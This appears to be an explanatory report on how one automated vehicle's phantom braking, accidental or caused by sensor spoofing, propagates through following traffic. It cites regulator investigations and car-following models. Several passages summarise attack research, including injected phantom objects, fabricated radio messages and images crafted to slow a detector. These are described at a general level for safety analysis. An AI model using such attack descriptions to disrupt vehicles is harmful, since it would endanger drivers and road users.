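# How one automated vehicle's perception error spreads through traffic

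## Perception errors, spoofing and the traffic behind

In an automated vehicle, a computer system does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking for long stretches of a trip. The system builds a picture of the road from sensor readings and acts on it. Sometimes the picture includes an object that is not there, leaves out one that is, or puts a real car at the wrong distance or speed. Engineers call these faults perception errors. When the picture includes an obstacle that does not exist, the vehicle often brakes for it, which drivers call phantom braking.

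The cars behind then have to slow down as well. How many slow down, and by how much, is mostly a matter of traffic engineering, and researchers have studied it far less than the errors themselves. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on deliberate interference with vehicle sensors in *Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* and found that most of it covers only the single vehicle, not the line of cars behind it or the road as a whole.

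### From sensors to brakes

Most automated vehicles combine several kinds of sensor. Cameras supply images in which software finds vehicles, lane lines and signs. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves and works well in rain and fog, though its picture is coarse. Lidar does a similar job with laser pulses and produces a detailed three-dimensional cloud of points. Ultrasonic sensors cover the area close to the car, and satellite positioning places the car on a map. Makers choose different combinations. A driverless taxi from Alphabet's Waymo carries 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars, according to 箫雨 (2026), in *美国自动驾驶出租车独立日趴窝Waymo回应：拥堵干扰正常运营*. Tesla switched in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

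Software turns the raw readings into a list of objects, each with a position and a speed. Where two sensors cover the same stretch of road, the software can compare them, so a true reading from one may override a false reading from the other. A planning step uses the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead to work out how hard to accelerate or brake, and a final step converts that figure into throttle or brake pressure. Wang, Shang and Stern (2024), in *Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Vehicles*, describe these last two steps as an upper and a lower controller.

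An error that gets into the object list therefore tends to run straight through to the brakes. The planning step does the same arithmetic for a phantom car 30 metres ahead as for a real one, and the braking that follows is the correct response to a false input. (This is why a workshop may find nothing wrong with the brakes.)

Perception errors can be accidental, as when software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, or deliberate. Spoofing causes deliberate errors by feeding a vehicle false signals or messages, whereas jamming overwhelms a sensor with noise. Li and colleagues point out that jamming is usually easier to detect, because the sensor stops receiving anything useful and the system can then warn the driver to take over. A successful spoof triggers no such warning. Here, "the misled vehicle" means the vehicle whose perception error starts the trouble, whether or not anybody intended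 the error.

### Who is driving

What happens in the seconds after a perception error depends partly on whether a person is there to correct it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of automation in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Level 0 has no sustained automation. Level 1 controls either speed or steering, and Level 2 controls both. At these levels the human is still the driver, and someone who stops watching the road is neglecting that role. In its summary chart, SAE (2022) tells users of these features that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals". From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is engaged, though a Level 3 system may ask the human to take over. The chart's example of Level 4 is a local driverless taxi.

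Automatic emergency braking is outside the scale because it acts only briefly. It can still brake when there is no hazard, even in a car that a human is otherwise driving.

The most common automated system that matters for the traffic behind is adaptive cruise control (ACC). It uses the car's own sensors to keep a set time gap to the car ahead, which is the distance to that car divided by the following car's speed. At 25 m/s (56 mph), a time gap of 1.5 seconds is 37.5 metres. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds data that vehicles ahead send by radio. These data allow more accurate following, faster response and shorter gaps, according to Shladover, Nowakowski and colleagues (2015) in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*. They distinguish CACC from platooning, in which tightly coupled vehicles keep a constant distance instead of a constant time gap. Both ACC and CACC are Level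 1 systems, but Shladover and colleagues expect vehicles at higher levels to follow one another about as well. Measurements of ACC cars are therefore somewhat relevant to driverless cars, at least to how they follow other vehicles.

Human-driven and automated vehicles will share roads for the foreseeable future. Everything that follows concerns these conditions, which traffic engineers call mixed traffic.

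### What a follower responds to

Wang and colleagues write the behaviour of any vehicle in a line, human or automated, in one general form:

$$\dot{v}_i = f(s_i, \Delta v_i, v_i)$$

The left side is the acceleration of vehicle $i$. On the right, $s_i$ is the gap to the vehicle ahead, $v_i$ is the vehicle's own speed, and $\Delta v_i$ is the relative speed (the speed of the vehicle ahead minus $v_i$, so it is negative when the gap is closing). The function $f$ differs between humans and ACC systems, but it takes these three inputs for both.

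The equation has no term for why the car ahead slowed down. If one car brakes for a deer and another slows in exactly the same way for an obstacle that isn't there, identical followers starting at the same gap and speed will also slow identically. Accidental phantom braking is therefore useful evidence about how traffic would respond to spoofing. Because it has happened on public motorways for years, researchers can study that response without spoofing a car there.

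The argument has limits. A human driver who can see past the misled vehicle may notice that the road ahead is empty and brake later or less than for a real hazard. A CACC follower responds to radio data as well as to the gap. The initial gap may also depend on the type of vehicle in front. In a driving-simulator study, *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), human drivers kept longer margins on average when more of the trucks were automated. This was entirely because the mix of vehicles they followed changed, as their gaps behind any one type of vehicle stayed the same. So a modeller should not assume that the gap behind an automated truck matches the gap behind a car, even if $f$ is the same.

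Accidental events also cannot show how hard, how long or how often a deliberately misled car would brake. They are evidence of how the traffic behind responds to a given slowdown, but the slowdown that spoofing would cause needs a separate estimate.

### The running example

Complaints about Tesla cars give a realistic example of a slowdown. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated phantom braking in 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from February 2022 to June 2026. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the investigation, counts about 25,900 reports after duplicates were removed. Typically the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed with nothing ahead in its lane, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually cancelled the braking with the accelerator. No car came to a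 complete stop, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

The middle of that range gives the example used from here on. A car travelling at 25 m/s (56 mph) loses 6.7 m/s (15 mph) in 2 seconds because its system has registered an object that is not there. It ends at 18.3 m/s (41 mph). If the braking is steady, the deceleration is 3.35 m/s², about a third of the acceleration of gravity, and the car covers 43.3 metres in those two seconds instead of 50. A follower that held 25 m/s throughout would end up 6.7 metres closer and still be closing at 6.7 m/s. (The two figures agree only because the braking lasts exactly two seconds.)

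The possible decelerations vary widely around the midpoint. Losing 10 mph in three seconds takes a deceleration of 1.5 m/s². Losing 20 mph in one second takes 8.9 m/s², which is six times as hard and close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. Few of the real events may have combined the largest loss with the shortest time, but an estimate based only on the midpoint needs checking towards both ends of the range.

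The Tesla record does not prove that phantom braking is harmless. Drivers who complain can describe the car right behind them, but not what happened to the tenth car back. Most of them also cut the braking short, which nobody can do in an empty robotaxi. NHTSA also said that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

False activations of automatic emergency braking have a worse crash record. By April 2024, NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints about them in Honda CR-V and Accord cars, 31 of which alleged a crash. Across all sources, it listed 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. For the Honda Insight and Passport, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) lists 475 reports, three of them alleging a crash. These crash shares are not strictly comparable, since people are more likely to complain after a crash than after a fright. Still, the difference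 between zero collisions in about 25,900 Tesla reports and 31 alleged crashes in 1,294 Honda complaints is large. The most likely explanation is harder braking, since emergency systems are designed to brake hard.

### Three routes to other vehicles

One vehicle's perception error can affect others physically or through messages. Several vehicles can also go wrong together without affecting one another, and an estimate has to treat that case separately.

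A perception error can spread through ordinary car following, with no communication link between vehicles. When the misled vehicle slows, the gap behind it shrinks and the next driver or ACC system reacts, then the one after that. Each vehicle adds its own delay before the next can respond. Cars in the next lane may also be affected when drivers swerve out of the way or a stopped car blocks a merge.

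The message route needs vehicles that exchange data by radio. A misled vehicle may warn others about an obstacle that does not exist. In *PHANTOM*'s (2025) scenario, a car that classifies an optical illusion as an obstacle brakes hard and sends an emergency message to every vehicle within the 300-metre range of a roadside radio unit, and those vehicles brake or choose new routes. At 25 m/s, with a 1.5-second time gap and cars about 5 metres long, 300 metres of a single lane holds about seven cars. A message can reach all seven nearly at once, whereas braking would spread from one car to the next.

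Messages can also disrupt traffic when no sensor has erred. In the simulations of *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles* (2025), some vehicles received data meant for the vehicle directly ahead of them. This disturbed their spacing and speed, but no collisions occurred in any of the four scenarios.

Many vehicles can also fail from a common cause, such as a shared software fault, map error or lost connection. They may fail at once or one after another, but unlike in a cascade, one vehicle's trouble does not cause the next one's. If the others would still have failed without the first vehicle on the road, the cause was common.

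The size of a cascade depends on gaps, speeds and reactions, and it may die out after three cars or grow over thirty, while the size of a common-cause failure depends on how many vehicles share the fault and meet the conditions that trigger it. Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the switch to cameras alone, a change across the whole fleet. The total of 25,900 Tesla reports therefore gives some indication of how widespread the fault was, but doesn't measure how far one car's braking travelled. One kind of failure can also follow the other. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that in Wuhan in March 2026, a lost link to the cloud stopped 80 to 100 of the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxis in the road, and cars behind ran into some of them.

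### What can happen, and the order of the estimate

A slowdown can shrink, stay the same or grow as it passes from car to car. Suppose the misled vehicle in the running example slows by 6.7 m/s. If the first follower slows by 5 m/s, the second by 3.5 and so on, the line absorbs the disturbance, and a driver some way back never has to brake. If each follower slows by about 6.7 m/s, the line passes the disturbance on unchanged. If they slow by 7.5, then 8.5, then 10 m/s, the line amplifies it, and a car far enough back may have to stop even though the misled vehicle never did. Engineers call a line that shrinks small disturbances string stable. A follower that has too little gap or reacts too slowly collides with the car ahead. If vehicles reach the slow stretch faster than they leave it, a queue forms that can last long after the braking ends.

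For automated vehicles now in use, *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) reports strong amplification along a line of vehicles at 10 m/s (22 mph), with both human and automated followers, and only weak amplification at 20 and 30 m/s. At those higher speeds, automated followers still amplified more often than human ones. The running example starts at 25 m/s, between the two speeds with weak amplification. The same perception error could travel further in slow, dense traffic, even though the misled car has less speed to lose.

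Estimating how the error spreads starts with the misled vehicle's speed, second by second, from the moment of the error until the vehicle is back at its normal speed. A car-following model (a specific choice of $f$) then gives the next vehicle's response, and applying the model to each follower in turn shows whether the slowdown shrinks or grows. The next step is to check whether any follower runs out of gap. The estimate then adds delayed merges and blocked vehicles in other lanes, followed by any messages between vehicles. A full simulation of mixed traffic combines these parts, and its results can help compare measures that limit the spread.

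## Working out what the misled vehicle does

To draw the misled vehicle's speed profile (its speed over time), an analyst has to work out whether the false object makes the vehicle brake at all, how hard it brakes, what ends the braking and how quickly it regains its speed.

### From a false reading to the brakes

A typical detector produces a new list of objects about ten times a second, and engineers call each round a frame. A false object in a single frame usually has no effect, because tracking software links detections from one frame to the next and many systems act only on an object detected in several frames in a row.

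Suppose the software accepts an object only after detecting it in three consecutive frames, and the false object appears in any one frame with probability $p$. If the frames were independent, the false object would be accepted with probability $p^3$, which is 12.5% for $p = 0.5$ and 73% for $p = 0.9$. These figures are too low for most accidental errors because real frames aren't independent. A shadow that resembles an obstacle now will probably still resemble one a tenth of a second later.

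Tracking can also help an error persist. Trackers bridge short gaps to avoid losing a real car that briefly disappears behind a lorry, but this can also turn a flickering false object into a steady one. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, include this among the rules they drew from 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, drones and ground robots. They describe each step from sensor to brakes as a condition the error has to meet, and conclude that "component-level success does not guarantee system-level harm".

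Waiting for more frames also delays the response to real obstacles. Three frames take 0.3 seconds, during which a vehicle at 25 m/s travels 7.5 metres. The emergency brake in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) requires several consecutive scans. In simulated crossing cases, it braked needlessly in 799 of 71,497 trials (1.1%), but failed to brake in about a quarter of the collisions it could have avoided.

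Sensor fusion, which compares one sensor's data with another's, is the next stage that can stop an error. How often it does so depends on the design, and a car with only cameras has no second type of sensor to check them against.

The software then checks whether the object is in the vehicle's path, or soon will be. This check can stop an earlier error from going further, but it can also introduce a new one. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), an entry to a simulation contest, an early version of the braking rule fired in 29 of 46 sampled runs that had no hazard. Most of the triggers were real cars parked at the kerb. The software drew a box around each car in the camera image, and when the camera viewed a car at an angle, the corners of the box extended into the planned path. The vehicle's object list would contain no phantom, but the traffic behind it would see the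 same needless braking.

The planner may brake for a falsely detected car that is still far away if the software predicts that the car will cut in. Zhang and colleagues list this among the ways a modest position error grows between perception and braking.

The planner's response to an object depends on which system is in charge. ACC slows the car, often gently, to restore its time gap. Automatic emergency braking usually relies on time-to-collision, the seconds until impact if both vehicles keep their present speeds, and brakes hard once this falls below a threshold. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated a car with a threshold of 1.2 seconds. In their runs without errors, emergency braking never exceeded 6 m/s².

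For example, a car travelling at 25 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² for a stationary phantom 30 metres ahead needs 52 metres to stop, so it is still doing 16.3 m/s when it reaches the phantom's apparent position. If the system drops the object at that point, braking ends after about 1.5 seconds and the car has lost 8.7 m/s, a little under 20 mph. A system that keeps braking once triggered would bring the car to a full stop. The rule for releasing the brakes therefore matters as much as the rule for applying them, and it is much harder to find in published descriptions.

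### Drawing the speed profile

Most profiles can be approximated with a few straight lines. The vehicle starts at speed $v_0$, loses $\Delta v$ over a braking time $t_b$, stays at the lower speed for a time $t_h$, and then regains its speed at a steady acceleration $a_r$. Compared with a car that never slowed, its delay is

$$D = \frac{\Delta v}{v_0}\left(\frac{t_b}{2} + t_h + \frac{\Delta v}{2a_r}\right)$$

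The three terms are the time lost while braking, while travelling slowly and while speeding up again. The table applies the formula to a car that is travelling at 25 m/s and speeds up again at an assumed 1 m/s². The first three rows cover the range of the Tesla complaints, and in the last row the car stands still for five seconds.

| Profile | Speed lost | Braking time | Deceleration | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
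| Mild slowing | 4.5 m/s (10 mph) | 3 s | 1.5 m/s² | 0.7 s |
| Running example | 6.7 m/s (15 mph) | 2 s | 3.4 m/s² | 1.2 s |
| Sharp slowing | 8.9 m/s (20 mph) | 1 s | 8.9 m/s² | 1.8 s |
| Emergency stop | 25 m/s (56 mph) | 4.2 s | 6 m/s² | 19.6 s |

The stop delays the car about seventeen times as long as in the running example, although the car brakes less than twice as hard. Deceleration mostly determines whether the next driver can react in time, while the delay depends more on how much speed the vehicle loses and how slowly it recovers. In the running example, most of the delay comes from the recovery. A driver who presses the accelerator to recover at 2 m/s² cuts the delay from 1.2 seconds to 0.7.

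Constant deceleration is a simplification, because brakes take time to build up force. If the deceleration instead rises steadily to a peak and falls steadily back, the peak is twice the average. The running example would then peak at 6.7 m/s², which a driver behind would see as an emergency. An analyst who has only the speed lost and the time taken should try both constant and rising-and-falling deceleration.

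Some errors need a different kind of profile. A false object that comes and goes can produce several dips in speed in a row. Li and colleagues expect this from spoofing on the move, because its success changes from moment to moment. A false car in the next lane may keep a vehicle from changing lanes or merging. The vehicle's speed hardly changes at first, but on a slip road it eventually runs out of road and has to stop. In these cases the important quantity is how long the vehicle waits, which the analyst has to set from how long the error lasts and the vehicle's rules for trying again.

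### The Tesla investigation

The best field record of phantom braking is NHTSA's Tesla investigation, PE22002. When the agency opened it on 16 February 2022, it had received 314 owner complaints, up from 99 at the end of 2021. The investigation covered braking by cruise control, Autopilot and the system Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving in cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA treated automatic emergency braking separately because that system also gives the driver audible and visual warnings when it intervenes.

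By the end of the case, NHTSA had 1,182 complaints of its own and 25,731 from Tesla, with some overlap. It listed no injuries or deaths. It closed the case on 29 June 2026 without action against Tesla, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but left open whether a defect exists and reserved the right to act later.

Reports had become rare by then. NHTSA counts 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 up to the closure. Better software is the most likely reason for the decline, as Tesla had released two updates in February and March 2022 that were meant to reduce unexpected braking. Publicity also partly affected the count, since NHTSA noticed that complaints clustered around a recall, the opening of the investigation and news stories. Owners may also have got used to the braking, or learned to cancel it and not bothered to report it.

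Complaints are good evidence that the slowdowns happened, of what they felt like and of how drivers responded, but poor evidence of how often they happened. The 25,900 reports for 695,000 cars work out to 3.7 per hundred cars over more than four years, but one owner can report many events and most drivers report none. Calculating a rate per mile would also require the number of miles driven with the system on.

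The reported losses of 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds are rough too, because they are startled drivers' estimates. Better data exist. In *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), NHTSA asked Tesla for measurements from 148 recorded clips of slowdowns that Tesla's records classed as false positives. The measurements were peak and average deceleration, duration, and speed before and after. These are almost all the inputs a speed profile needs, with only the recovery missing. NHTSA did not publish the values when it closed the case, so outsiders still have only a range and not a distribution.

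Even when braking events are recorded, someone has to decide which ones were false. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) describes this as a basic difficulty in road tests of emergency braking, where engineers often rely on human judgement. For example, braking for a pedestrian who then steps back may look wrong on video but have been right at the time.

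### Harder braking in robotaxis

Tesla drivers could press the accelerator, and usually did. Robotaxis are better evidence of what the software does on its own, though most published cases involve test vehicles with a safety driver aboard.

NHTSA investigated Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, from May 2024 to March 2025. The agency examined the hard braking that Zoox's software had commanded, instead of relying on complaints. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), Zoox's fleet of 258 vehicles contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused an injury.

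Zoox described two of the collisions in its recall papers. On 24 April 2024 in Las Vegas, a test vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside, just as a motorcyclist behind was accelerating, apparently to overtake. The motorcycle hit the back of the vehicle. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up fast behind another test vehicle and crossed from its left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle.

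The cyclist and the motorcyclist were really there, but the software misjudged what would happen next or how strongly to respond, so these are not perception errors in the strict sense used here. They still belong in the estimate because a follower responds to the braking whatever caused it. The San Francisco case also shows that the initial condition can be unusually bad. The approaching motorcycle helped trigger the braking, so the vehicle braked just when the road user behind was closest and closing fastest. An estimate that assumes a follower at a steady 1.5-second gap would miss this.

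Zoox updated the software in its test vehicles in July 2024 and in its driverless vehicles that November, and it filed a recall in March 2025. It reported no repeat of either problem after April 2024, and told NHTSA that it considered neither one a defect because they were low in severity and such situations were unlikely. Four collisions are too few to establish how likely the situations are, but they show that needless braking can injure someone behind the vehicle at city speeds, which the Tesla record alone would not suggest.

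Injuries to test drivers are another source of evidence. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) summarises the news site TechCrunch's analysis of records from the US workplace-safety regulator. Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, largely from aggressive braking. One injury, in Phoenix, kept a driver off work for over 150 days after the car braked for unknown reasons. Hard braking without an obvious cause also led to at least two more of the injuries. Zoox drivers described repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for road debris that did not exist.

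Both companies replied that the injuries should be seen against the millions of miles their test fleets drive, and Zoox added that hard braking is sometimes necessary. The mileage is a fair point about frequency, but the injuries suggest that some of the braking was much harder than in the running example, since losing 15 mph over two seconds would rarely hurt a belted adult. However, injury reports don't include decelerations, and some of the stops had nothing to do with perception. Zoox vehicles, for example, can stop suddenly when an internal fault shuts down the automated system.

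### How often a false object leads to braking

Deliberate spoofing has no field record comparable to Tesla's, and tests of whole vehicles are scarce. Li and colleagues explain that safety precautions often restrict experiments on real vehicles to the sensors, so researchers learn that a false object appeared but not how the vehicle would have responded. Experiments on separate sensors usually keep both the sensor and the source of interference still, which makes spoofing easier than on a moving car. Simulations can follow the error through to the brakes, but they lack real sensor data. Most of this work looks only at the targeted vehicle, so Li and colleagues propose connecting driving software to traffic simulators to show the effect on the vehicles behind.

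Some of the scoring systems have the same gap. In the contest that *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* was entered in, a car loses all its points for a scene if it hits something in front or to the side, but not if another car hits it from behind. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* acknowledges that this rewards conservative braking.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports end-to-end tests on a real vehicle, which drove autonomously using Autoware, an open-source driving system, with a safety driver aboard. The planner consistently treated a phantom obstacle as a real one, and the vehicle made full emergency stops. The stops were more abrupt when the phantom appeared only at short range. The tests are good evidence that a phantom can get through a complete driving system, but little evidence of how often one would, because the researchers arranged the trials to produce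 phantoms.

In simulations, Ganiuly and colleagues inserted phantoms directly into the list of detected objects, and 41.8% of highway runs ended in emergency braking. The braking exceeded 6.5 m/s² in 29.4% of those events. In the simulations in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), another vehicle sent the false data by radio, and a car wrongly placed in the lane ahead led to needless braking on 9 of 12 clear roads. This rate is higher, but it includes any needless braking, not just emergency braking, and comes from only 12 roads.

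Not every false detection produces full braking, and assuming that it does is the most common mistake in estimates. In the simulation by Ganiuly and colleagues, multiplying the two percentages for emergency braking shows that about 12 phantoms in 100 caused braking harder than 6.5 m/s². Treating all 100 as hard braking would overstate the number of severe events about eightfold. These phantoms had already passed the detector, and no other sensor could contradict them, so the share of false sensor readings that lead to hard braking would be even smaller. Some of the 58 phantoms that triggered no emergency braking may still have caused milder slowing through cruise control, which these percentages don't include.

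The exact values are not very reliable. Ganiuly and colleagues set emergency braking to begin at a time-to-collision of 1.2 seconds, yet they report some emergency braking in error-free runs where time-to-collision never fell below 1.6 seconds. Their controllers were also deliberately simple. The method of working out what share of errors gets through each stage does carry over to other vehicles. In their results, how steadily a false object persisted mattered more than how precisely it was placed, so the first thing to find out about any particular error is how persistent it is.

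It is better to run each kind of profile through the later steps separately, and weight the results by how often each profile occurs, than to average the outcomes into one typical profile. If 12 phantoms in 100 cause hard braking and the rest do nothing, the average is a gentle slowing that no vehicle performed. A line of cars might absorb that slowing completely but fail to absorb a single instance of hard braking.

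### Braking too late

When an automated vehicle misses an object, it usually doesn't slow down at first, then brakes harder than it otherwise would. Ganiuly and colleagues hid the car ahead from a simulated driving system for more than 0.4 seconds in highway driving. When the car reappeared, the system treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds later than normal on average. It crashed in 27.3% of these runs and in none without the error. The system also braked about half a second late when it overestimated the distance to obstacles by 20%.

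NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes a field example that fire crews saw on 20 June 2026. An empty Zoox vehicle drove into an emergency scene hidden by heavy smoke, then braked hard while trying to steer away. A remote operator had to guide it back out.

Slow computation can delay braking just as effectively as a missed object. *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied this in simulation. The car's detector lists the objects in a camera image one after another until it produces an end marker, so its running time depends on the image. Certain altered images raised that time from the normal 0.1 seconds or so to an average of about 3.2 seconds. Over a 40-second drive, the car would get about 12 updates on its surroundings instead of 400.

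A driving simulator supplied the camera images, and a traffic simulator connected to it moved the other vehicles. In the car-following test, the automated car collided in all 40 runs under attack and in none of the normal ones. Its controller tried to compensate for the delay by predicting where other vehicles would be, but such predictions usually reach only about two seconds ahead, which is too short to cover it.

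A short calculation shows why the result was so one-sided. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s with a stationary queue 100 metres ahead. If it responds after 0.1 seconds, it can stop by braking at a steady 3.2 m/s². A further delay of 0.6 seconds, the average in the missed-object runs, raises this to 3.8 m/s², which is still well within the brakes' capacity but less comfortable for the driver behind. If the car responds after 3.2 seconds, it has already covered 80 of the 100 metres and would need to brake at 15.6 m/s², well beyond what ordinary tyres can manage. Braking at 8 m/s², it would hit the queue at 17.5 m/s (39 mph).

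The true delay can be even longer. If the detector processes one image at a time, as the number of updates implies, it can't detect an event that occurs just after it takes in an image until it processes the next one. The response would then come 3.2 to 6.4 seconds after the event, depending on when the event occurs.

Chen and colleagues found that the delay could make the car run a red light because it was acting on an old image of a green one. The delay could also make the car start late on green. The green phase in their simulation lasted 20 seconds, so a delay of 3.2 to 6.4 seconds would waste 16% to 32% of it for every car waiting behind. This is the study's clearest effect on neighbouring cars, but it is calculated from the delay, and the researchers did not measure a queue.

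Their evidence has other limits. They assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of the detector and a delay that stayed at its maximum. The altered images also made the detector's output wrong as well as late, so the collisions cannot be attributed to delay alone. They also switched off emergency collision avoidance in the other vehicles. The test shows that a car can hit the vehicle in front when its perception slows down thirtyfold. The simulation had no following traffic, so the test did not measure what the next driver would have done.

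## Modelling how the driver behind responds

The misled vehicle's speed profile is the input for modelling the first car behind it. To calculate that car's response, an analyst needs to choose a specific function $f$ in the general equation $\dot{v} = f(s, \Delta v, v)$. About ten times per simulated second, a computer uses the equation to calculate the follower's acceleration, then updates its speed and gap. The resulting speed profile becomes the input for the second follower.

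### Two models and one sign convention

For human drivers, traffic engineers often use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM):

$$\dot{v} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT - \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The first two terms in the square brackets describe a driver speeding up towards a preferred speed on an empty road. The third describes braking and grows quickly once the actual gap $s$ falls below the gap the driver wants, $s^*$. The driver wants a longer gap at higher speeds, and a longer one still when closing in on the car ahead.

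| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | Preferred speed on an empty road | 30 m/s |
| $T$ | Desired time gap | 1.5 s |
| $s_0$ | Gap left when standing still (jam distance) | 2 m |
| $a$ | Maximum acceleration | 1.4 m/s² |
| $b$ | Comfortable braking | 2.0 m/s² |

*Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008) gives these values for a "normal" driver, except for the preferred speed, which is 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) in the paper.

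ACC is simpler. A common model of it is linear:

$$\dot{v} = k_1(s - \eta - \tau v) + k_2\,\Delta v$$

Here $\eta$ is the jam distance and $\tau$ is the time gap the system tries to keep, so the bracket is the difference between the actual gap and the intended one. The gains $k_1$ and $k_2$ set how strongly the car responds to a wrong gap and to a speed difference. With $k_1 = 0.02$, a gap 5 metres too short produces braking of only 0.1 m/s².

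In both equations, as before, $\Delta v$ is the leader's speed minus the follower's. Kesting and colleagues subtract the other way round and have a plus sign before the last term of $s^*$. *Compromised ACC vehicles can degrade current mixed-autonomy traffic performance* (Gunter, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses one convention for its general equation but needs the other for its IDM formula, so copying both as printed produces a modelled driver who ignores closing speed. Mixing the conventions can cause worse errors. In the running example, putting a negative $\Delta v$ into Kesting and colleagues' formula makes the driver accelerate at 0.7 m/s² towards a car that has just slowed down.

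### The first follower in the running example

Before the error, the follower is travelling at a steady 25 m/s. Setting the IDM's acceleration and relative speed to zero gives the steady gap:

$$s_e = \frac{s_0 + vT}{\sqrt{1-(v/v_0)^4}} = \frac{39.5}{0.72} \approx 55 \text{ m}$$

This is a time gap of 2.2 seconds, although $T$ is 1.5 seconds. In the IDM, drivers leave a longer gap when they are already close to their preferred speed.

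Now suppose the misled vehicle loses its 6.7 m/s all at once. The closing term in $s^*$ is $25 \times 6.7 / (2\sqrt{2.8})$, or about 50 metres, and the wanted gap jumps from 39.5 to 89.5 metres. The acceleration is then

$$1.4\left[1 - 0.48 - \left(\frac{89.5}{54.9}\right)^2\right] \approx -3.0 \text{ m/s}^2$$

An ACC car with $k_2 = 0.10$ responds much more weakly. Its gap hasn't had time to change, so the first term is still zero and the second is $0.10 \times (-6.7)$, or about −0.7 m/s². The car keeps closing on the one ahead, and the gap term has to provide the rest of the braking later.

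Real braking takes time, so the sudden drop is only a quick way to compare models. The next table also gives the first follower's loss of speed when the misled vehicle brakes over two seconds and recovers at 1 m/s². For the ACC car with weak gains, the assumed values are $k_1 = 0.02$, $\tau = 1.5$ seconds and $\eta = 2$ metres. The last two rows use values from *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), which were fitted to a real 2015 luxury electric car at its shortest and longest following settings.

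| First follower | Starting gap | Braking after a sudden drop | Speed lost over the full profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM driver | 55 m | 3.0 m/s² | 3.6 m/s |
| ACC, weak gains | 40 m | 0.7 m/s² | 3.0 m/s |
| Measured ACC, shortest setting | 21 m | 3.0 m/s² | 5.0 m/s |
| Measured ACC, longest setting | 50 m | 1.8 m/s² | 3.6 m/s |

The weak ACC car loses the least speed, which seems good for the traffic behind, but it does so by letting its gap shrink from 40 metres to about 22. The IDM driver still has 44 of 55 metres left, though the larger starting gap is part of the reason. The ACC car also reaches its lowest speed late, about eight seconds after the braking began, when the misled vehicle has almost recovered. The IDM driver reaches its lowest speed after four and a half seconds.

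The delay matters for the cars further back. From the first follower to the fourth, IDM drivers slow by 3.6, 2.5, 1.8 and 1.4 m/s, while weak ACC cars slow by 3.0, 2.8, 3.0 and 3.3 m/s. The first ACC car turns a short, sharp dip in speed into a shallower but longer one. The longer dip gives the next car time to match nearly all of it, and that car then slows a little further to restore its gap. From the second follower on, the ACC cars slow more than the human drivers, and by the fourth the slowdown is clearly growing. Whether it keeps growing depends on a stability criterion that can be calculated directly from the gains.

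The measured car's $k_2$ is 0.44 at the shortest setting and 0.27 at the longest, well above the 0.10 in the example. At the shortest setting, it initially brakes as hard as the IDM driver. ACC is neither always gentler nor always worse than a human driver, so an estimate that uses a single "typical" ACC car could be wrong in either direction.

The starting gap matters at least as much. If the IDM driver is 37.5 metres behind, a true 1.5-second gap, the same sudden drop produces braking of 7.3 m/s² instead of 3.0. Even changing the preferred speed back to 33.3 m/s shortens the steady gap to 48 metres and raises the braking to 4.0 m/s². With $T = 1.5$, the steady gap is longer than 1.5 seconds, so an analyst who assumes a 1.5-second gap will start the calculation from the wrong gap.

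### What the models leave out

The IDM in its usual form has no reaction time. Wang and colleagues leave delays out for simplicity, as many studies do. If the IDM driver in the sudden-drop calculation responds one second late, the gap has already shrunk by 6.7 metres and the initial braking rises from 3.0 to 4.1 m/s². A two-second delay raises it to 5.8 m/s².

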